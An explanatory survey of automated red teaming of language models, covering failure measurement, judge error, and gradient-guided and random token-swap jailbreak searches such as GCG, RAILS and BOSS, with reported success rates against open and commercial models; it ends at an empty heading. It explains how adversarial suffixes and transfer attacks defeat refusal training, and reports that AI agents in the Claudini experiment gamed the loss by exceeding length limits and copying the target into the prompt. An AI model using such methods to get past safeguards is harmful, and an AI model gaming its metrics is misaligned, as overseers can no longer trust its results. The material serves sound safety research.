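# Searching for prompts that make language models fail, and why one found prompt covers few failures

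## Prompts, outputs and what counts as a failure

Red teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it produce outputs its developers do not want, such as instructions for a crime or a stranger's private data. People first did this by hand, typing to a chatbot and noting what went wrong. Researchers have since automated much of the work with algorithms that generate or adjust inputs and check the outputs of the model being tested, called the target model. Such a search typically returns a prompt, or piece of input text, on which the target model fails. People disagree about how much that prompt reveals. Some think a single counterexample is enough to show that developers do not have a model under control, while others think only a broad sample of failures, drawn in proportion to their probability, can show much. Both views depend on how language models generate text.

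### Tokens, probabilities and loss

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

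Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end.

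The probability of a whole output y after a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user sends a request that the developers want the model to decline, and that the output "I can help" is three tokens long. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.9. After "I", it gives "can" a probability of 0.1 and "cannot" most of the rest. After "I can", it gives "help" a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole output is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045.

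For outputs of realistic length, these products become extremely small, so researchers use the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The result is called the loss, and here it is 0.105 + 2.303 + 0.693 = 3.10. The loss is zero for an output that the model is certain to produce, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero.

Developers train a model by adjusting it to lower this loss, averaged over tokens, on the training text. A search for failures keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt to lower the loss on an unwanted output. For example, if rewording a request raised the probability of "can" from 0.1 to 0.5 and left the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, the probability of "I can help" would rise to 0.225 and its loss would fall to 1.49.

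### Why a prompt can fail on one run and not on the next

A decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws a token according to its probability, so "your" in the example above comes up about 15 times in 100. Most systems also have a temperature setting, a number that divides every score before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, all four words have probabilities close to 0.25. Engineers usually treat a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

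When outputs are sampled, a prompt has a probability of failure rather than a single outcome. If it fails 5% of the time, a tester who runs it once will most likely record a pass.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same request changes. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed altered the label of 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. These figures somewhat overstate how often a pass turns into a failure, because some requests moved mainly between refusal and partial compliance,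 and some of the changes came from the labelling model. All four models are small by 2026 standards, and the rates may not carry over to larger ones.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces the variation at temperature zero to rounding, since greedy decoding itself involves no chance. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. When the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then diverge. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed prompt ran alone and in four different batches. Three batches reproduced the original output and one departed from it at the 58th token, which shows that the effect exists but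 not how common it is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds similar differences when the type or number of graphics processors changes, and finds that more precise arithmetic removes nearly all of them.

Testers who run a model on their own machines can control much of this, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that testers using a hosted service usually cannot, even with a fixed random seed.

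### Refusals, gradients and access

After its first stage of training, on huge amounts of web text, a model has no particular tendency to decline requests. Developers add that tendency in later stages. Jurafsky and Martin describe a stage called instruction tuning, in which the training examples can include a request for someone's social security number followed by a polite refusal. In a further stage, preference alignment, developers supply pairs of answers and train the model to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable.

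This makes refusals more likely, but it does not eliminate the other outputs. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under unrestricted sampling any finite output can follow any prompt. (Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, which does rule out some outputs.) A search is therefore useful when it finds a prompt that makes a bad output likely, not merely possible.

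Gradients can guide such a search. For each number in a calculation, a gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. In training, those numbers are the model's weights, the billions of adjustable values that determine its behaviour. A prompt is made of tokens rather than numbers, but the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that can be treated as a position in space, with tokens of similar meaning close together. The gradient at that position indicates which small movement would lower the loss, but the movement almost always ends at a point that matches no token. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the 2023 method from which later work usually starts, therefore uses gradients only to propose replacement tokens.

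Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, which developers publish only for open-weight models. With a closed-weight model, outsiders can do little more than send prompts and read the replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed for this situation. One language model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Researchers can also use a transfer attack, in which they find prompts on an open-weight model and try them on a closed-weight one. This works only to the extent that the two models share a weakness.

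### Failures, judges and success rates

A failure is an input paired with an output that the developers do not want for that input. The input matters because "Yes, you can drink that" is a good answer to a question about tap water and a dangerous one to a question about bleach. A trigger prompt is an input that leads the target model to a failure. When outputs are sampled, the same trigger prompt may produce good answers on other runs.

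The judge decides which outputs count as failures. It may be a person, another language model, a trained classifier, or a rule as simple as a few lines of code that look for a social security number. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that the judge counts as failures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge's verdict from the standard that it is supposed to apply. Let α be the true share of attempts that fail by that standard. If the judge catches a share T of the real failures and wrongly flags a share F of the acceptable outputs, the success rate it will report on average is

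T × α + F × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems each have an actual failure rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But it reports a failure rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of attempts fail, and that the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The reported failure rate is then 5.85%, and about 85% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. People can check flagged outputs afterwards. Perez and colleagues regard missed failures as more serious, because a whole type of failure may go undetected.

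The number of tries also affects the attack success rate. If a prompt fails with probability p on each run, it fails at least once in K independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 98%. The 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, in which one attack method had 392 sampled replies per request and scored 89%, while GCG had one reply per request and scored 31%. They also sent 160 unaltered requests, with no attack method applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, and sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries, the decoding settings and information on how well the judge performs on that model.

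### Three questions for a red team

Red teamers may want to know whether a certain failure can happen, how often it happens, or in how many ways it happens. Each question needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism, because it isn't meant to measure anything. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist, because it may have missed the prompts that cause them.

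A failure rate is only meaningful for a given distribution of prompts. It will differ between the prompts that ordinary customers send and those that determined attackers send. Even a long run of passes is evidence only about prompts like those the testers tried.

Counting the ways a model fails requires deciding which failures belong together because they share a cause or a pattern. Two models might each fail on one prompt in ten thousand, the first always through the same trick and the second through hundreds of unrelated ones. A single repair might fix the first model but would barely help the second, even though both fail equally often. Coverage is the share of a model's failures that a set of found failures represents, and it depends on how the failures are grouped or on how probable they are.

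### Testing by hand, and why nobody can test everything

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave the model two chances to fail. Afterwards, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without safety measures.

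The dataset shows that these models could fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, but they were trying to cause trouble, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Because payment depended on the number of conversations completed, some filled in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement between them and the original attackers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or no success.

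The dataset contains clusters of attacks on many subjects, including 916 attacks that sought personal information, but it has gaps. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Staff at the company also discovered that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released data had no attacks of that type.

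More workers would have filled some of these gaps, but no number of workers or computers could try everything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10⁴⁶, prompts of exactly ten tokens. Testing them all at a billion prompts per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only 100 tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and testing them at the same speed would take more than 3,000 years. Real prompts are often far longer than ten tokens. Every test of a language model, by hand or by algorithm, therefore tries a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and its results depend heavily on how the testers choose them.

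## How gradient-guided token search finds a prompt

Most token-swap searches start from a target string, the exact words that the searcher wants the target model to produce, and look for the prompt that makes those words most probable. For a target string y, the problem is to choose the tokens of the prompt x that minimize the loss

L(x) = −log P(y | x)

Often only part of the prompt can change. For example, the searcher might keep a request word for word and adjust only a suffix, a short run of tokens placed after the request.

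Testing even small changes takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten free positions, almost 500,000 prompts differ from the current one by a single token. The searcher would have to run the model on each of them to find the best one, and would then have changed only one token.

An image classifier is easier to fool than a language model because pixels can change by tiny amounts, which lets an attacker follow the gradient in many small steps. Tokens can't change gradually, and if the attacker optimizes embeddings and then replaces them with the nearest real tokens, the loss may change a great deal. Token-swap methods therefore use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try.

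### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked out the estimate for classifiers that read text one character at a time. They write each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to that character. Replacing character a with character b then subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another. If the loss changed along a straight line, the swap would change it by

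∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

This is a first-order estimate, which uses the slope of the loss at the current text and ignores curvature. Estimating the effect of every swap at every position takes one forward pass through the model, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient.

For token embeddings, the same estimate is (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a is the embedding of the current token, e_b is the embedding of its replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss at that position. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of (e_b − e_a) and g, then adding up the results.

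HotFlip had a simpler goal than later searches. It raised the loss on the correct label until the classifier gave any wrong label. By changing up to 10% of the characters, it made a news classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles with a confidence of at least 0.9. Replacing whole words was much less successful. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to preserve the meaning of a film review, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

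HotFlip ranked swaps by their estimated effect on the loss, without computing the exact loss of each candidate. That may be good enough when many different errors would count as success. Bad estimates are more of a problem when the prompt must produce one particular string, and later methods compute the exact loss of their best candidates before accepting one.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the current loss is 3.2 and embeddings have only two entries. The token the search might replace has the embedding (1, 0), and the gradient there is (2, −1). Token A has the embedding (0.5, 0.4), so switching to it changes the entries by −0.5 and 0.4. The predicted change in loss is (−0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × −1) = −1.4. The same calculation for two other tokens gives −1.1 and −0.6. The search then runs the model with each of the three tokens in that position to get the exact losses.

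| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.4) | −1.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| B | (0.7, 0.5) | −1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| C | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Token A ranked first in the estimates but would increase the loss. The search keeps B, which raises the probability of the target string from e^−3.2 (about 0.041) to e^−2.6 (about 0.074). Choosing by the estimates alone would have selected A and lowered the probability to about 0.030.

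All three estimates were too optimistic, and in this example the error is largest for A, which lies farthest from the current token. The gradient gives the slope at the current token, and the slope can change on the way to another. The estimates were still useful because they narrowed a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens to three candidates, two of which improved the prompt.

The search then computes a new gradient with B in place and repeats the step, usually at another position. It can get stuck at a local minimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though changing two tokens together might.

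### One trigger for many inputs

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined the first-order estimate with exact loss calculations. It also changed the objective from altering one input to finding a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error when added to any input in a dataset. The loss to minimize is therefore an average over the dataset, approximated with small batches of examples. For each position in the trigger, the algorithm ranks the whole vocabulary by the first-order estimate. It then works through the positions from left to right, computing the exact loss for the highest-ranked tokens and carrying a few of the best partial solutions forward.

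Wallace and colleagues targeted, among other models, a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Among pairs where one sentence does follow from the other, adding a single word made the classifier label 99.43% as contradictions. This is more informative than an error on one input because it suggests a systematic flaw in the classifier. They traced the effect to biases in the training data, where certain words tended to appear with certain labels.

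They also attacked GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. No trigger could make a fluent model give one exact output after every possible input, so they searched for one that minimized the average loss over a set of racist statements. Thirty handwritten statements worked about as well as a much larger collection.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) used the same kind of search for a harmless purpose, finding prompts that draw out what a model has learned, such as facts or how to recognize a sentence's sentiment. After ranking the candidate tokens with the gradient, it computes their exact scores on a separate batch of data and keeps the best one for the next round. Using a separate batch makes it less likely to keep a token that helps only on the examples used for ranking. Later researchers used AutoPrompt as a standard baseline.

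### Searching over the prompt and the output together

Searching with a target string requires specifying the exact output, but an auditor may not know it in advance. For example, they may want to find any inoffensive prompt that leads to any offensive output. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) therefore search for the prompt x and the output o together. A function φ(x, o) scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor is looking for. In this example, it would reward inoffensive tokens in the prompt and offensive tokens in the output.

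The pair counts only if the model really produces o after x under greedy decoding. That condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Jones and colleagues replace it with the log-probability of the output and maximize

φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

where λ sets the weight of the second part. If P(o | x) is above 0.5, every factor in the product must be above 0.5 too. Each token of o is then the most probable one at its step, and greedy decoding is certain to produce o. Much lower probabilities often turn out to be enough.

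Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), replaces one token at a time in either the prompt or the output. Output tokens need special treatment. Suppose that the output has three tokens and the algorithm is considering a token v for the second place. The log-probability is then

log p(o₁ | x) + log p(v | x, o₁) + log p(o₃ | x, o₁, v)

The first term doesn't depend on v. The second comes from the model's distribution over next tokens, so a single run gives its exact value for every token in the vocabulary. Only the third needs an estimate. AutoPrompt estimates the whole sum from the gradient at v's embedding, but that gradient reflects only v's effect on the tokens after it, not how likely v itself is to appear. Nothing follows the last token of the output, so the gradient of the log-probability there is zero and gives no guidance.

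AutoPrompt computes the gradient at the current token. ARCA instead puts several randomly chosen tokens in the position, computes a gradient for each, and ranks the vocabulary by the average. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate for tokens far from the current one, which is where the estimate for token A went wrong. Like the other methods, ARCA then computes the exact objective for the top-ranked tokens and keeps the best one.

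One test compared ARCA with two other search methods, AutoPrompt and GBDA. Each method searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make GPT-2 produce short toxic phrases taken from comments on news articles. The prompt could not share any tokens with the phrase, which ruled out simple copying. The list included 592 phrases of three tokens, and each method had five runs per phrase. On these phrases, ARCA's normalized success rate was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. GBDA, a method from 2021, stores a table of probabilities over the vocabulary for each position, adjusts the table by gradient descent, and reads off the most probable tokens at the end.

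"Normalized" means that the rate leaves out every phrase that no run of any method produced. Without this adjustment, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded. Some of the excluded phrases may be impossible to get from GPT-2 with greedy decoding, while others may have a prompt that every search missed. The experiment can't distinguish the two cases, so the 58% is useful for comparing search methods but doesn't measure how many such phrases the model can produce.

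Because the output was fixed in this test, the exactly computed term could not affect the ranking, so ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt came from the averaging alone. The term matters when the output can vary. In the search for inoffensive prompts with toxic outputs, ARCA reliably found examples, while AutoPrompt never found one.

### GCG and the affirmative opening

GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, so a searcher has to overcome only the low probability of the chosen words. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to attack chat models that had been trained to refuse.

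GCG's target string is an affirmative opening that agrees to help and restates the request. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will probably carry on. The target restates the request because an opening of just "Sure" might reward a suffix that replaced the request with a harmless one. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it would fit only one request, and because a model can comply in many ways and may assign a low probability to the chosen wording. But the loss covers only the opening, and a model can produce it and then decline, so a low loss does not guarantee a failure.

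Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the suffix and list the most promising replacement tokens for each position.
2. Draw a random sample of single-token swaps from all the lists together.
3. Run the model with each sampled swap to find the exact loss.
4. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and runs all its exact checks there, while GCG spreads the same number of checks across all positions. Suppose the best swap at position 2 would lower the loss by 0.1 and the best swap at position 7 would lower it by 0.9. If AutoPrompt has chosen position 2 for this step, it can lower the loss by at most 0.1, whereas GCG has a chance of finding the better swap. GCG's published algorithm also adopts the best sampled swap even when every sampled swap raises the loss, which sometimes lets the search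 leave a local minimum.

The same procedure can produce one suffix for many requests. Zou and colleagues add up the gradients across requests to rank the replacements, and add up the losses to choose among them. They start with one request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which worked better than starting with all of them. They can also add up losses across several models, but combining gradients is straightforward only when the models divide text into the same tokens.

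GCG was tested on two open-weight chat models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In the first test, the model had to produce each of 100 harmful strings exactly. In the second, a separate suffix was optimized for each of 100 harmful requests, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. In the third, a single suffix was optimized on 25 requests and tried on 100 new ones.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
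|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| A suffix for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix on new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

On Vicuna, GCG's lead was largest when the test required exact strings. It produced 88 of 100, and GBDA produced none. The strings in the full benchmark average 16 tokens, far longer than the three-token phrases in the ARCA experiment, although GCG could also use longer prompts. When any compliance counted as success, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on Vicuna. The choice of search algorithm seems to matter most when the target is very specific or the model is harder to attack.

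On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded more often on new requests (84%) than suffixes made for a single request did on that request (56%). Perhaps a suffix that must work for 25 requests depends less on the quirks of any one of them. One string therefore produced many failing inputs. It probably exploited the same weakness each time, in which case those inputs are all examples of one kind of failure.

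### Prompts that work on other models

Researchers had already noticed that prompts found on one model sometimes work on another. Wallace and colleagues used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to find a trigger that also worked on a 345-million-parameter version. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic phrases and gave them to the much larger GPT-3. GPT-3's output began with the same token as GPT-2's in half the cases and was toxic in a fifth.

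Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on several open-weight models together so that the suffixes would transfer to other models. They then tested them on commercial chat models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the best result for any single suffix and the share of requests for which at least one suffix worked. The single suffixes include a long one made by joining three others.

| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one suffix |
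|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The results range from near-total success to almost none. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked best on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on text from ChatGPT, so the models may share weaknesses. PaLM 2's figures are not fully comparable with the rest, since the researchers sampled eight replies from it per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any complied.

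The last column shows that trying several suffixes covers more requests than using one. On GPT-4, no single suffix worked for more than 34.5% of requests, but at least one worked for 46.9%. The researchers ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, so repeating the same suffix would have added little, and most of the gain must come from differences between the suffixes. A second prompt with a worse overall score can still succeed on requests where the best one fails.

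Lowering the loss does not always make a prompt transfer better to other models. In one search run on four open-weight models, success on commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the open-weight models levelled off. The later suffixes had probably overfit those models. The prompt with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one for auditing a different model.

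These five commercial models are now several generations old, and the attack success rates against them are only of historical interest. Researchers still reported successful transfer in experiments from 2026, but mostly to models well behind the current leaders.

### Searching with predicted gradients, or none

GCG uses the gradient to propose swaps and the exact loss to choose between them. Two 2026 papers help show how much each part contributes.

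*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, a search method that doesn't use the gradient. RAILS makes random token swaps in the current prompt, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best. It needs the model's output scores but not its weights. With the same suffix length and number of loss calculations, the plain version of RAILS succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and GCG succeeded on 45% (±5 points). For this model and number of loss calculations, swaps proposed using the gradient were hardly better than random ones, so most of the progress must have come from checking the losses and keeping the best swap.

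The full version of RAILS reached 80%. One of its additions is a stricter loss. The usual loss scores each target token as though the model had already produced all the earlier ones, so a prompt can score fairly well by making the later tokens likely, even if the model never produces the first. The added loss assigns a large fixed penalty to every token after the first one that greedy decoding gets wrong, so improvements later in the string don't count until the beginning is right.

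The other addition deals with prompts that produce the opening but not a harmful answer. RAILS stores every prompt it evaluates. When the search ends, it selects half of its candidates for their low loss and half from random points in the search, runs the model on them, and uses a judge to find the ones that cause real failures. Candidates selected only for low loss were often near-copies. Mixing in prompts from other points in the search raised the success rate at this stage from about 78% to 86%.

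GCG had no such final selection in the comparison, so part of the jump to 80% comes from RAILS's extra tries and access to a judge. Even so, RAILS is the clearest example among these newer methods of variety helping in practice. It returns up to 20 different prompts per request instead of one. Nurlanov and colleagues measure whether any of them works, but not whether they reveal different weaknesses or the same one in different words.

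Because RAILS doesn't use gradients, it can also combine models that divide text into different tokens. Prompts found this way succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 53.5% for GCG's transferred prompts. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rates were much closer, at 22.0% and 19.5%.

A cheaper gradient is the other option. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, keep GCG's procedure but predict the gradient instead of calculating it. As a model processes a prompt, it produces hidden states, which are lists of numbers partway between the input and the output. The researchers fit a linear formula that takes a hidden state and returns an approximate gradient:

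predicted gradient = A × h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and A and b come from examples with known gradients. The prediction replaces the backward calculation, which takes much of the time in each step. The search still uses the exact loss to choose which swap to adopt, so a poor prediction can waste checks but can't by itself make a bad swap look good.

GCG was tested on the open-weight model Qwen2.5 3B with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded 49.4% of the time with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. In the settings where the attacks worked at all, predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per unit of time. The formula applies only to one model and one type of prompt, so anyone who changes either may have to fit it again, and predicted gradients save time overall only if they save more than the fitting takes.

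Ciosek and colleagues also tried a suffix of random tokens without any search, and it succeeded on 5.9% of the same requests. On Llama 2, the random suffix reached 8.1%, compared with 17.2% for ordinary GCG, so random tokens alone achieved almost half of GCG's success rate in that test. This baseline shows how much the whole search contributes, but it is little help in measuring the gradient's part because it also omits the exact checks. The plain version of RAILS is a better test of that part because it keeps the checks and makes the proposals random.

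The attack had much less effect on Qwen3 4B, a newer model from 2025. GCG succeeded on 5.0% of the HarmBench requests with exact gradients and 4.4% with predicted ones. Neither version succeeded on any of a second set of requests. Predicting the gradient makes the search faster, but the search still produces one optimized suffix per request.

### Many short runs instead of one long run

GCG uses its whole budget to improve a single prompt, with each step starting from where the last one ended. BOSS, the method Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *Breadth Beats Depth*, instead performs many short runs, so a run that begins badly uses only a small part of the budget. It keeps the suffix at the end of each run, continues the most promising few, and selects a winner from all of them.

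BOSS also changes how the search compares suffixes that must work for several requests. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.1 on four requests, and another has losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The first has the lower average, 1.0 against 1.05, but it hardly works on the fourth request. BOSS adds a measure that averages only the highest losses. If this measure includes only the single highest loss for each suffix, the second suffix does better, with 1.2 against 3.1. BOSS combines this measure with the ordinary average and a count of the requests whose loss is below a set threshold.

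When the search used Llama 2 7B Chat, BOSS raised GCG's success rate on that model from 43.7% to 78.7%. The average over seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. The benefit varied widely, and on Gemma 7B the rate rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%. The additional starting runs and the method of choosing among suffixes both contributed.

In BOSS, Xiao and colleagues use varied suffixes during the search to find a better single suffix, then evaluate only that one. An auditor might have more use for the discarded suffixes, particularly any that worked on requests where the chosen one failed, but the method does not select for that.

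### Search algorithms written by AI agents

People designed the earlier search algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, language models that can write and run code with little supervision, designed new ones. The main agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received the code and results of 33 earlier methods, then repeatedly proposed a new variant, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and examined the result, usually without human involvement.

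In one part of the experiment, the algorithms had to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the task tests how well the algorithm optimizes. The best algorithm after 100 rounds had an average loss of 0.12 on the targets used for development and 0.26 on new ones. The best earlier method, with automatically tuned settings, had losses of 1.70 and 2.45. Algorithms from the project were also better than earlier ones at attacking a safety filter and a model trained to ignore hidden instructions.

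Most of the agents' improvement came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Their few original additions were mainly ways to escape local minima. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with GCG alone and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The winning algorithm builds on a method that, like GBDA, optimizes blends of tokens and pushes each position toward a single token. Such methods had failed completely in the GCG experiments on exact strings, but evidently more because of the particular versions Zou and colleagues tried than because of a basic flaw in the approach.

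Some agents found ways to lower the reported loss without improving the algorithm. One made the suffix longer than allowed and searched for random seeds that happened to give a low loss. Its results improved sharply on the development targets but not on new ones. Another, using GPT-5.5, noticed that the prompt was longer than the target and put the target into the starting prompt. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

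The agents worked to lower the loss on a given string. *Claudini* presents strong evidence that automated research can improve this kind of optimization, and anyone testing a model with open weights now has better tools for finding a prompt that produces a chosen output. Neither the scoring nor the final ranking rewarded finding a second prompt that made the model fail for a different reason.

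## Trivial solutions that the search returns

A trivial solution is a prompt that scores well on the search objective but reveals little or nothing about the failure the tester is looking for. A search can return one because it keeps whichever prompt scores best. One of the AI agents in *Claudini* found a trivial solution by putting the target string into the starting prompt.

Suppose a library's chatbot recommends detective novels and isn't supposed to give away endings. A tester chooses the target string "The gardener did it" and searches for prompts that make this output likely. One prompt gets the chatbot to reveal the ending and gives the string a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. Another asks the chatbot to repeat the string, which raises the probability to 0.9 and lowers the loss to 0.11. The search returns the second prompt because its loss is lower, even though only the first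 gets the chatbot to give away an ending.

The tester wanted the chatbot to produce the sentence and also to be the source of the information, but the objective includes only the first requirement. Whenever an objective leaves out something the tester cares about, some prompts will meet the objective without meeting the tester's needs, and they are often easier to find than prompts that do both. A stronger search algorithm doesn't solve this and may make it worse, because it is better at finding whatever has the lowest loss. Testers can add the missing requirement to the objective, restrict the prompts that the search may try, or check the results afterwards, but each of these fixes has drawbacks.

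### Copying from the prompt

The request to repeat a sentence is an example of copying. The loss measures only how probable the output is, regardless of where its content came from. Jones and colleagues addressed this by banning shared tokens, which is easy to enforce because the search can skip every token that appears in the target string.

The rule also excludes real failures. If a visitor asks the library's chatbot "Did the gardener do it?" and it confirms that the gardener did, it has given away the ending, but the rule excludes this prompt because it shares the word "gardener" with the output. The rule can also miss copying when the prompt and output have no tokens in common, such as when the prompt gives the sentence in French and asks for an English translation.

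Jones and colleagues tested a similar restriction when searching for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a US senator. Many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalized words. When they allowed only lowercase tokens in the prompt, ARCA's average success rate fell from 72% to 55%, and AutoPrompt's fell from 58% to 30%. Some of the lost successes were presumably trivial, and others may have been useful prompts that needed a capital letter, but the averages don't show how many were of each kind.

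### Replacing the original request

Suppose the tester asks the chatbot who the murderer is, then searches for a suffix that makes the reply begin with "Sure". A suffix that tells the chatbot to forget the question and name the book's author would work well. This is overriding, in which the prompt cancels the original request. To avoid it, Zou and colleagues chose a target string that restates the request.

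In the library, such a target might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". But the tester now needs a different target for each request, and the loss depends more on the exact wording. A suffix that led the chatbot to reply "It was the gardener" would score poorly even though that reply reveals the ending.

Overriding is harder to prevent when the search can change the words of the request, since swapping "murderer" for "author" changes the question. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds a second judge, a language model that decides whether the altered prompt means the same thing as the original question. This check takes extra computation, and the search can still exploit any change of meaning that the second judge misses.

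Some attacks accidentally replace the request with a different task. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One method translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, probably because the model took translation to be the task.

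### Agreeing without giving anything away

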